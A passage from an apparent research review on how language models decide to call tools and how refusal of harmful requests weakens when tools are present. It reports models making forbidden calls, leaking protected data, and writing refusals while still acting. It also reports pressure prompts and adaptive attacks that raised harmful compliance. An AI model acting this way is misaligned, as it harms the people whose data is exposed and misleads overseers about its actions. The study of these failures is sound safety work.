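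They also measured the tag's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. It averaged 32.28 on execution prompts and 25.11 on analysis prompts, a gap of 7.17. Adding μ raised the analysis average to 32.50, an increase of 7.39, or 1.03 times the gap. Subtracting μ lowered the execution average to 24.80, a decrease of 7.48, or 1.04 times the gap. A ratio of 1 would mean that the vector reproduces the whole effect of changing the verb.

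In a separate test with vectors fitted at neighbouring layers, layer 24 was the earliest at which adding and subtracting the vector both worked completely. At layer 22, adding the vector produced calls on only 82 percent of analysis prompts, and subtracting it still left calls on 46 percent of execution prompts. Random vectors of the same length mostly had little effect, but one produced calls on 18.7 percent of analysis prompts at layer 24.

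A probe could distinguish the two kinds of request with an AUROC above 0.9 as early as layer 1, long before the vector has this control. The network needs many more layers to turn the information that the user wrote "discuss" into a decision about tools.

After layer 24, three attention heads raise the tag's logit. These heads attend more to the format template on execution prompts than on analysis prompts, and adding μ to an analysis prompt brings their contributions close to the execution level. This suggests that the format template first sets up the tendency to call a tool, and that later layers draw on the template again when they produce the tag.

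Gong and colleagues describe the vector as both sufficient and necessary for a call. Sufficiency is well supported on these prompts. Subtracting μ shows that a push in the opposite direction can prevent a call, but it doesn't show that the signal is necessary, and calls in longer conversations often survive the subtraction.

### Transfer to other tools and longer tasks

The researchers tested the same direction, fitted only on coding prompts, in other settings. They used 100 new pairs each for web search, SQL database queries and email, with new schemas and verbs such as "retrieve" and "dispatch". They tested longer tasks on τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service conversations. Its telecom conversations ranged from 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and included 16 to 43 tools. A third test used requests that imply a task without naming an action, such as a remark that the user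 has not got round to something yet.

| Setting | Calls suppressed by subtracting μ | Answers turned into calls by adding μ |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 100% | 100% |
| SQL | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 100% | 100% |
| Telecom conversations | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Requests without an action verb | 93.1% | not tested |

In the first three settings, Gong and colleagues took the vector's direction entirely from coding but used data from the new tool to set its length, matching the size of the difference between call and no-call prompts. The prompts also kept the same general scaffold. In the telecom conversations, they applied the vector unchanged, and a random vector of equal length switched at most 1.5 percent of decisions.

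The telecom results are the most informative because the conversations are closest to how people use agents. The model still made almost two thirds of the calls after the vector was subtracted, so those calls must often have depended on something else or had a much stronger signal along the same direction. Gong and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With 199 calls, sampling error alone is consistent with a true suppression rate of roughly 30 to 43 percent, and the range is wider if decisions from the same conversation tend to be similar.

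### A default that analysis requests suppress

Gong and colleagues argue that the scaffold prepares a call for any request containing a task and that analysis verbs suppress it, rather than execution verbs creating the signal to call. Part of the evidence comes from 300 tasks with different openings. The last column is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), calculated here from the average probabilities.

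| Request, with the full scaffold | Prompts leading to a call | Average call probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting, unrelated question or empty turn | 0% | at most about 0.0005 | below −7 |
| Task without a verb | 32.3% | 0.331 | −0.7 |
| Neutral verb and task | 86.7% | 0.855 | 1.8 |
| Execution verb and task | 100% | 0.9993 | 7.3 |
| Analysis verb and task | 0% | 0.008 | −4.8 |

Relative to neutral verbs, execution verbs raise the call rate by only 13 points, while analysis verbs lower it by 87. But the rate cannot exceed 100 percent, which limits how far execution verbs can raise it. In log-odds, the effects are nearly symmetrical, with an increase of about 5.5 and a decrease of about 6.6, though these figures are rough because the log-odds of an average can differ from the average of log-odds. The comparison also depends on the baseline, since the neutral verbs "handle"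 and "process" already tell the model to do something. Relative to the bare task, execution verbs have a larger effect than analysis verbs. These comparisons suggest that the call rates alone do not establish suppression.

The activations provide better evidence. Most of the difference along μ arises in layers 20 to 23, and about 78 percent of it comes from the MLPs, which process each position separately. Gong and colleagues decomposed the MLP outputs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of features. Each feature has a fixed direction and an activity that varies with the prompt.

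A feature that only suppresses tool calls can still produce a difference vector that points towards calling. Suppose each unit of a feature's activity adds −2 along μ, and its activity is 1 on an execution prompt and 4 on an analysis prompt. The feature contributes −2 on the execution prompt and −8 on the analysis prompt, so subtracting the analysis value from the execution value gives +6.

Over the four layers, features more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on execution prompts (9.5 against 4.8). The execution features contributed most in layer 20, while in layer 23 the analysis features contributed four times as much as the execution features. One strong feature in layer 23 points towards words such as "none" and "nothing" and is most active on requests to discuss or explore. Suppression of tool calls on analysis prompts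 appears to explain more of the difference, but execution verbs clearly contribute too.

The researchers then set the contributions of the five strongest suppressing features to zero. The share of analysis prompts on which the model called a tool rose from 3.0 to 25.5 percent, compared with 2.5 percent when they removed randomly chosen features from the same layers. The five features suppress tool calls, but removing them closed only 9 percent of the distance between the two groups of activations.

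In a larger intervention, the researchers exchanged all the MLP outputs in these four layers between paired prompts. Analysis prompts that received the execution outputs led to calls 95 percent of the time. When the researchers restored the original value along μ and left the rest exchanged, the rate dropped to zero, which is strong evidence that these layers influence the decision through this direction. Execution prompts that received the analysis outputs still led to calls 93 percent of the time, even though their activations had moved about three quarters of the way along μ towards the analysis side. This fits a default towards calling, where the model keeps calling unless the push against it is large. It also means that the MLPs in these layers seldom suppress a call by themselves.

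Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 and Llama models on tasks that ranged from trivial to impossible without a tool. With neutral instructions, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482, so both often called tools that should have been unnecessary. But in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B used the provided calculator on 49 percent of arithmetic problems and a search tool on only 22 percent of factual questions. The strong default in the coding prompts evidently does not extend to every tool and task.

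### The same tests in seven models

Gong and colleagues repeated the analysis on six more models, fitting a separate vector for each. The table gives the layer where they intervened (counting from zero), the results of the conversation tests with the vector at its original length, and the ratio of contributions from analysis-side features to those from execution-side features. A ratio above 1 favours the suppression account.

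| Model | Layer | Conversations: calls suppressed | Conversations: answers turned into calls | No action verb: calls suppressed | Feature ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26 of 36 | 61.3% | 83.0% | 100% | 3.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24 of 36 | 36.7% | 70.0% | 93.1% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 of 40 | 97.0% | 73.0% | 100% | 2.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31 of 32 | 88.4% | 7.5% | 100% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31 of 32 | 91.3% | 69.0% | 100% | 1.30 |
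| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 25 of 40 | 75.0% | 92.0% | 100% | 1.61 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 35 of 40 | 95.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% | 2.11 |

The ratio exceeds 1 in every model, and copying the full activation produced calls on at least 93.5 percent of analysis prompts in each. The vectors' effects varied more across models. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding the vector turned only 7.5 percent of answers into calls. In Granite, subtracting the vector suppressed about a third of calls on requests without an action verb, but scaling it by 1.5 raised this to 88.5 percent.

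The models in the table are less comparable than they look. The vectors for Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral came from telecom conversations in τ²-Bench, not coding tasks, and Qwen3.5-4B's conversation test also used the telecom domain. The perfect score for Qwen3.5-9B on requests without an action verb is doubtful, because a random vector 1.5 times as long as the fitted one suppressed 73.8 percent of those calls.

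In both Qwen3.5 models, the intervention was at the input to the last layer. A vector so close to the output might work just by raising the score of the tag, which would reveal little about how the model decides. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tested this possibility for the choice between tools. They averaged the activations on two or three example requests for each tool, then used the difference between two tools' averages to switch the model from one to the other. With 15 invented tools, this worked for 77 percent of tool pairs in Qwen3-8B and for 56 to 78 percent across eight models.

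As a control, they built a second direction from the output weights for the tool names, which directly raises a name's score. Near the last layer, this direction worked at least as well as the one based on activations, but in the middle layers of the three models they examined, including Qwen3-4B, the activation-based direction switched more calls. Gong and colleagues report no such control. Their case is stronger for Qwen3-8B, where twelve layers remain after the intervention, than for the Qwen3.5 models.

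The vectors in all seven models concern a single yes-or-no decision, so they are at most a small part of the evidence for a broader agentic mode. The prompts were also ordinary tasks, so the results don't show how models decide whether to call a tool when a request is harmful.

### Whether the call was needed

Gong and colleagues' measure does not account for whether a call was correct. A call counts the same as a correct one even if the model chose the wrong tool, supplied bad arguments or did not need a tool. Whether a tool is needed also depends on the model, since one model may be able to do a multiplication that another cannot.

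Cheng and colleagues therefore had each model try every problem ten times without tools. If it failed at least once, they counted a tool as necessary. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| | Arithmetic | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, called | 438 | 69 |
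| Tool needed, not called | 140 | 146 |
| Tool not needed, called | 1,526 | 108 |
| Tool not needed, not called | 1,896 | 494 |
| Share of mismatches | 41.7% | 31.1% |

In arithmetic, the model called the calculator on 76 percent of the problems where it needed help and on 45 percent of those where it did not. Most mismatches in arithmetic were unnecessary calls, while most on TruthfulQA were missed calls. The criterion is strict, because one wrong answer in ten is enough for a tool to count as necessary. An unnecessary calculator call may also do very little harm.

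Cheng and colleagues also trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both probes often succeeded, but their directions were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the final prompt position. In most mismatches between need and action, the first probe had correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, a pattern the researchers call a "knowing-doing gap". Forcing or blocking calls according to that probe cut Qwen3-8B's mismatches from 41.6 to 9.4 percent on new arithmetic problems and from 30.5 to 19.9 percent on TruthfulQA.

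The probe could be predicting failure from visible features of the problem rather than from a representation of the model's own limits, since long expressions with large numbers are hard for most models. The weaker results on TruthfulQA, where the wording gives fewer clues to difficulty, support this explanation. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because the signal is useful either way.

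Prompt instructions are a less selective way to control tool calls. When Sun and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to use tools sparingly, it dropped useful calls along with unnecessary ones, and accuracy fell by 17.3 points for each call saved per task on easy problems and by 42.4 points on hard ones. Across their models, combining a probe for whether a tool was needed with a short sentence prefilled at the start of the reply reduced calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent.

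### Writing a call and receiving its result

When a model calls a tool, both the call it wrote and the result that comes back enter its context, and either could affect the final answer. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images. Both agents write short programs, for example to crop an image or do a calculation. In one case the program only displayed the original image again, so the call added no visual information.

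The researchers edited replies the agents had already generated, making the changes before the final answer. In the format-only condition they kept the call and replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the result-only condition they removed the call and kept the result. They also ran each agent with an instruction not to write code. For each condition, the table shows how often the agent's answer and the unedited agent's answer to the same question were both right or both wrong.

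| Task | DeepEyesV2, no tools | DeepEyesV2, result only | DeepEyesV2, format only | Thyme, no tools | Thyme, result only | Thyme, format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world images | 82.9% | 82.8% | 90.0% | 92.4% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Reading text | 90.7% | 92.8% | 93.9% | 95.9% | 99.0% | 96.5% |
| Charts | 83.3% | 85.8% | 90.8% | 93.0% | 96.3% | 95.9% |
| Reasoning | 76.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 89.6% | 88.8% |

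Removing the tool results changed DeepEyesV2's pattern of right and wrong answers less than removing the calls did. Its score on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, was 88.1 percent normally, 87.1 percent without the results and 80.2 percent without the calls. For Thyme, removing the results changed the pattern slightly more than removing the calls. So writing a call can change what a model does next even when the tool returns nothing.

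However, "format" here includes the program in the retained message, which may record where the model looked in the image or how it set up a calculation. Removing the message also removes some of the model's work, and that could explain much of the effect in DeepEyesV2. Testing a call with the same structure but irrelevant code would separate the effect of syntax from the effect of that work. The Thyme result is based on few calls, because the model used a tool on only 255 real-world questions and 16 chart questions, compared with 2,195 and 7,499 for DeepEyesV2.

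Guo and colleagues also asked whether tools let the agents solve problems that could not be solved without them. Either the same agent without tools or a separate model trained only to reason in text also solved 93.2 percent of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0 percent of those that Thyme did. Counting both alternatives makes the overlap larger than a comparison with the same agent alone would. On TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, DeepEyesV2 without tools missed 46.5 percent of the 168 problems it had solved with them. Part of that loss may come from the instruction not to write code, which was unfamiliar to an agent that had learned to answer with tools available.

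## The same harmful request in chat and with tools

Gong and colleagues studied tool calls on ordinary tasks. When a request is harmful, refusing in text does not prevent harm if the model still makes the tool call. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found many runs in which a model called a forbidden tool and then told the user it could not help.

### A written refusal and a forbidden call

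Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5. Each model acted as an assistant in six fields (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure) with four or five simulated tools. The users made requests that the field's rules forbid, such as asking for patient records from a drug trial, and most gave a pretext, such as an emergency. The study has 17,420 usable runs, including those with harmless control requests.

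Hard-coded rules detect a forbidden call from the tool's name and, in two fields, from its arguments. In the pharmaceutical field, a query for `patient_records` is forbidden, but a query for a summary of side effects is not. A forbidden call counts even if other software blocks it. On the control requests, the rules raised a false alarm in 3.8 percent of runs, but in 14.2 percent of DeepSeek's runs. To detect refusals, the researchers searched the model's final message for phrases such as "I cannot" and excluded messages that also revealed protected data.

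Even when the system prompt told the models to check authorization before calling any tool, 219 runs (about 5 percent) combined a written refusal with a forbidden call. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call varied widely. It was 79.3 percent (211 of 266) for GPT-5.2 when the system prompt encouraged tool use, and 1.0 percent for Claude with the cautious prompt.

Not all of these cases show a model's text contradicting its actions. The final message comes after every tool call, so a model may have fetched the data, noticed the problem and withheld the data. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira think this makes exploration an unlikely explanation, but we would also expect one call followed by a refusal if the model reconsidered after seeing the result. The call is still a violation, because in a real system the query would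 already have run.

Some models recognized the problem before they acted. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved in its reasoning to follow good security practice. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the tools' access controls would stop anything improper. A keyword classifier put 222 of Claude's 254 unsafe runs in a similar category, though nobody has measured the classifier's error rate.

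### Conditioned divergence

Cartagena and Teixeira scored refusals and tool calls in the same run, with tools present, so their study does not compare chat with tool use, although later papers say it does. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an early comparison from 2024, in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful behaviours. GPT-4o had refused the same requests in chat, but people had rewritten the prompts for the agent.

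*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares how models handle the same request in chat and with tools. It uses 768 requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful, and writes each in three versions, for a total of 2,304 prompts. One version is for chat, one is for a model with tools, and one adds pressure to the tool version, such as a claim of special authority. The study checks the tool calls against twenty fixed rules, which cover problems such as a missing approval or a setting that includes protected health information. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each chat answer was a refusal.

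Their main measure, conditioned divergence, covers only the harmful requests that the model refused in chat:

D = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused 75.3 percent of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. When it had tools, about 150 of those 289 requests led to an unsafe call, so D = 150/289 ≈ 0.52. D excludes the 95 requests the model did not refuse in chat, so that a model's overall refusal rate does not determine the result.

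The table gives D with and without pressure. The fourth column, which is calculated from the other published rates, gives the approximate share of unsafe calls among requests the model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Refused in chat | D, tools | Unsafe with tools, if not refused in chat | D, tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% | 34.7% |
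| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% | 10.7% |
| Command-R-7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% | 9.8% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusal in chat is a poor guide to safety with tools. This is true when comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refuse about equally often in chat but differ by 29 points in D. But each model made unsafe calls less often on the requests it refused in chat than on the others. A chat refusal therefore has some predictive value, though very little in Qwen.

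Pressure added 14 points to D in Qwen and 6 in Mistral, and made almost no difference in the other three models. Most of the divergence was already present with ordinary tool prompts.

A model can have a low D without good judgement. Command-R called a tool on only 11 percent of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools on only 40 percent of benign requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama, so part of its apparent safety comes from rarely using tools.

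### Three kinds of system prompt

Both studies compared a neutral system prompt with one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. They used different measures, so the numbers cannot be compared across the two halves of the table.

| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool use encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Runs with a forbidden call (Cartagena and Teixeira)* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 5% | 26% |
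| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 27% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% | 43% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% | 36% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% | 40% | 85% |
| *Conditioned divergence (Gupta and colleagues)* | | | |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 8% | 4% | 18% |

The safety prompt lowered the share of runs with a forbidden tool call in all eleven models, by as much as 42 percentage points in GPT-5.2. It did so mainly by making the models less likely to use tools at all. GPT-5.2 made no tool call in 22 percent of runs with the neutral prompt and 67 percent with the safety prompt. When it did use a tool, it made a forbidden call in 89 percent of runs with the neutral prompt and 85 percent with the safety prompt.

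Encouraging tool use had less consistent effects. DeepSeek's forbidden calls fell by 29 points, largely because the share of runs without any tool call rose from 7 to 35 percent. Nobody has explained that rise. Divergence also fell in Qwen, Llama and Gemma, but each of those figures is based on at most 128 requests, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried blocking forbidden calls with the same fixed rules. The models attempted these calls about as often as before, but less protected data reached the user. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs that leaked data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

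### The same words with different surroundings

Gupta and colleagues changed the wording of the request along with the tools. Their chat prompts do not mention tools, while their agent prompts ask the model to use particular ones. For example, "Show me this student's private record" might become "Use the student record tool to retrieve this student's private record". The second version is a more direct command, which could by itself raise the rate of unsafe calls. The researchers acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of tool-oriented wording.

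In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) kept the original request and changed the context around it. They used harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents, excluding those that hint at a specific tool. In the first condition, the model answers in ordinary text. The second adds a system prompt that encourages tool use but provides no tools. In the third, the model sees the relevant tools but is told to reply in prose, and in the fourth it is told to call them. The table gives refusal rates in that order.

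| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, reply in prose | Tools visible, told to call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
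| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt alone has little effect. Refusal drops in all eight models once the tools are visible, despite instructions not to use them, and drops further with instructions to call them. Because the wording of the request is constant, this is better evidence that tools themselves weaken refusal than the earlier comparison.

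The scoring method also differs between the columns. A language model judged the answers in the first two conditions, while a program checked for calls to the harmful functions in the other two. Rodríguez and colleagues note that this difference and the added instructions could explain part of the gap. These two factors seem unlikely to explain all of it in Llama-3.1-8B, where refusal falls from 94 to 10 percent.

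### Harm after no call

Counting tool calls misses cases where a model gives harmful advice from memory without calling the tool. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) scored the answer whether or not the model called the tool. They gave seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a tool that fetches a web page. Each harmful request asked the model to use a given page for one of 296 harmful purposes, and the matching benign request asked for a summary of the same page.

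In the table, the last three columns are shares of all harmful requests.

| Model | Tool called, benign | Tool called, harmful | Harmful answer after a call | Harmful answer without a call | All harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 44.3% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 99.7% | 84.5% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
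| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 64.2% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.3% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 100.0% | 89.9% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 69.6% | 54.4% | 1.4% | 55.7% |

All seven models call the tool less often for harmful requests, so the harm influences the decision. But the call rate alone can mislead. Mistral-7B gives harmful answers to two thirds of the requests, nearly all without fetching the page, even though it looks the safest by call rate.

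Fetching a page is also milder than most of the forbidden calls in the other studies, because it changes nothing and a moderator might have good reason to open a harmful page. The call matters here mainly because, on average across the models, 74.5 percent of the answers after a call were harmful.

The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6 percent of their tool calls on harmful requests, from none in Mistral-7B to 46.6 percent in Mistral-Nemo. Nawal and colleagues counted only refusals in the same turn as the call, so it is less plausible than in Cartagena and Teixeira's cases that the model began refusing only after reading the page.

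A safety warning in the system prompt and a more restrictive tool description lowered tool calls on harmful requests by an average of 14.2 points in six of the models, but calls rose by 2.4 points in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Topic, operation and specificity

To find out which part of a harmful request makes a model less likely to call the tool, Nawal and colleagues split each of 147 of the requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (explain how to produce it) and a specific detail (step by step). They tested all eight combinations of keeping or removing these parts, putting a neutral phrase in place of a removed topic or operation and leaving the web address unchanged. The table shows how often, on average, the seven models called the tool.

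| Operation | Topic | Detail | Tool called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Removed | 86.3% |
| Neutral | Original | Removed | 84.8% |
| Neutral | Neutral | Kept | 83.3% |
| Neutral | Original | Kept | 81.6% |
| Original | Neutral | Removed | 74.0% |
| Original | Neutral | Kept | 70.6% |
| Original | Original | Removed | 66.3% |
| Original | Original | Kept | 48.8% |

The effect of the operation is the average of the first four rows minus the average of the last four:

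(86.3 + 84.8 + 83.3 + 81.6)/4 − (74.0 + 70.6 + 66.3 + 48.8)/4 = 84.0 − 64.9 ≈ 19 points

The same calculation gives averages of 8 points for the topic and 7 for the detail, but the effects interact strongly. Restoring the original topic lowers the call rate by less than 2 points when the operation is neutral, and by 22 points when the operation and the detail are both original. The models seem to respond more to the combination than to an alarming word. This is sensible because a question about a dangerous substance can be harmless.

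The effect of the operation ranged from 40 points in Llama-3.2-3B to −6 in Mistral-7B, where the original operation made a call more likely. The operation also had the largest effect in three closed models (GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5), at 23 to 51 points.

The neutral operations included "explain" and "discuss". In Gong and colleagues' coding prompts, "discuss" stopped Qwen3 from calling a file-writing tool, but here calls remained frequent, probably because fetching a page is a natural first step in discussing it. Nawal and colleagues caution that their replacements also changed how practical and natural the requests sounded. The 19 points therefore measure sensitivity to this part of the request, which may not be sensitivity to harm.

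### Refusal training without tools

Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. None of the examples contained a tool, so, as in the invented example of chat and tool requests, the training data included no harmful requests with tools. If text refusals and tool calls depended on entirely separate processes, this training would leave the models' tool calls unchanged. The table shows how often each model called the page-fetching tool after the training.

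| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Benign, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points, and the models still called the tool for nearly all benign requests. Refusal carried over from text to tool calls, but far from completely. Llama-3.2-3B became less likely to use the tool in general. The last three runs failed. Qwen2.5 produced repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool. Nawal and colleagues used one training recipe and one random seed, so the failures may be due more to the recipe than to the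 models.

### Newer models

Most of these results come from small or older open models. Gupta and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the open models Nawal and colleagues tested has more than 12 billion parameters. Among the eight models Rodríguez and colleagues tested, refusals fell least in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, which was released in 2026. The models in *Mind the GAP* were among the strongest available in February 2026, but their developers have since released successors.

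In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models from different releases, first directly and then through five agents built for scientific work. Each agent adds its own instructions, tools and software to the same model. The researchers tried each request three times and counted it as successful if at least one answer was harmful. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the model ran inside the agent. One request equals 2 points.

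| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

With DrugAgent, harmful compliance in GPT-5.2 rose from 2 to 72 percent. GPT-6-Luna showed no increase with any of the five agents, which suggests that developers can eliminate the increase for plain requests. However, Lee and colleagues still found increases in GPT-6-Luna when an attacker adapted the wording to the model's replies. Their agents also differ in many ways besides tools, such as how many times they call the model, so the table does not show what caused the earlier increases.

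Recent models also had low rates of harmful action in *SEAM* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer. Claude Opus 5.5 never took the harmful action and completed 78.4 percent of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in 3.6 percent of runs at low reasoning effort and 0.2 percent at high effort. The 0.2 percent rate is not good evidence of safety, because at high effort the model failed to finish 94.7 percent of the harmful tasks and 74.7 percent of the harmless ones. *SEAM* tested the models only as agents, so these rates do not show whether the same models would have refused more often in chat.

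## The internal refusal signal when tools are present

A model that refuses a request in chat but carries it out with tools may no longer represent the request as harmful, or may still do so and comply anyway. Gupta et al. and Nawal et al. examined the models' activations to find out which. Both teams computed a refusal direction from conversations without tools, then applied it at the last token of a prompt with tools, just before the model starts an answer or a tool call.

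### Two refusal directions

Gupta and colleagues subtracted the average activation on benign chat requests from the average on harmful ones at every layer between 35 and 85 percent of the model's depth. They took the difference at the layer where the two averages were furthest apart as the refusal direction. The activation's projection onto this direction should be high when the model is about to refuse.

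Nawal and colleagues instead computed their direction by comparing chat requests that the model refused on safety grounds with requests it answered, leaving out replies in which the model only said it lacked the ability. Their direction tracks the model's response, while Gupta and colleagues' direction tracks the harmfulness of the request. Gupta and colleagues also computed a direction from refused and answered requests, and its cosine similarity to their main direction was between 0.69 and 0.86, so the two kinds of direction are related but not identical.

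### Lower readings with tools

Gupta and colleagues compared the refusal signal on 96 harmful requests in chat and with tools present. In the table, *t* is the average drop divided by its standard error, so values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. The last column shows how well a low signal predicts an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Average drop with tools | t | AUC for unsafe calls |
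|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 | 5.6 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 5.1 | 0.76 |
| Command-R-7B | 26.4 | 9.7 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2,902 | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.86 |

Activations have very different scales across models, so the drops can't be compared directly. The distance between harmful and benign chat requests along the direction is about 7 in Mistral and 18,500 in Gemma. The drop is about a fifth of that distance in Mistral and a sixth in Gemma, so most of the signal remains.

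AUC is the same measure as AUROC, so if we pick one Qwen run with an unsafe call and one without at random, the run with the unsafe call has the lower refusal signal 81 percent of the time. Llama has the highest AUC, even though adding tools hardly changes its signal. A low signal can therefore indicate which requests a model is likely to act on, even if tools did not lower it.

Other features of the prompt could also explain the prediction. A third of the prompts had a safety reminder in the system message, which reduces unsafe calls and may also raise the reading. The wording of the request could also matter. When Nawal and colleagues tried to distinguish tool calls on harmful requests from calls on neutralized versions, a reading along a single direction reached an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90 in six models, but a classifier that saw only the characters of the request reached 0.97 to 0.98. Gupta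 and colleagues report no comparison with a text classifier.

### Restoring the chat reading

If the lower reading causes unsafe calls, raising it to its chat level should prevent them. Gupta and colleagues did this with a narrow form of activation patching that changes only the component along the refusal direction *u*:

x′ = x + (reading in chat − reading with tools) · u

In the earlier two-number example, the activation with tools was (2, 2), with a reading of 2.8 along *u* = (0.6, 0.8), and the chat reading was 5.6. The patch adds the difference between the readings along *u*, 2.8 · (0.6, 0.8), and produces (3.68, 4.24). The result has the same reading as the chat activation, (4, 4), but is a different activation because the patch leaves the component at right angles to *u* unchanged.

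The table gives the results on 300 harmful prompts per model. The last three columns are shares of the unsafe calls.

| Model | Prompts with an unsafe call | Unsafe calls reversed | Replaced by a safe call | Replaced by no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 24% | 9% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 12% | 34% | 6% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13% | 90% | 3% | 87% |
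| Llama-3.1-70B | 61% | 13% | 3% | 9% |

In most reversals, the model made no tool call. When a patched model did call a tool, the call was still unsafe 80 to 96 percent of the time. The direction seems to affect whether the model acts much more than how safely it acts.

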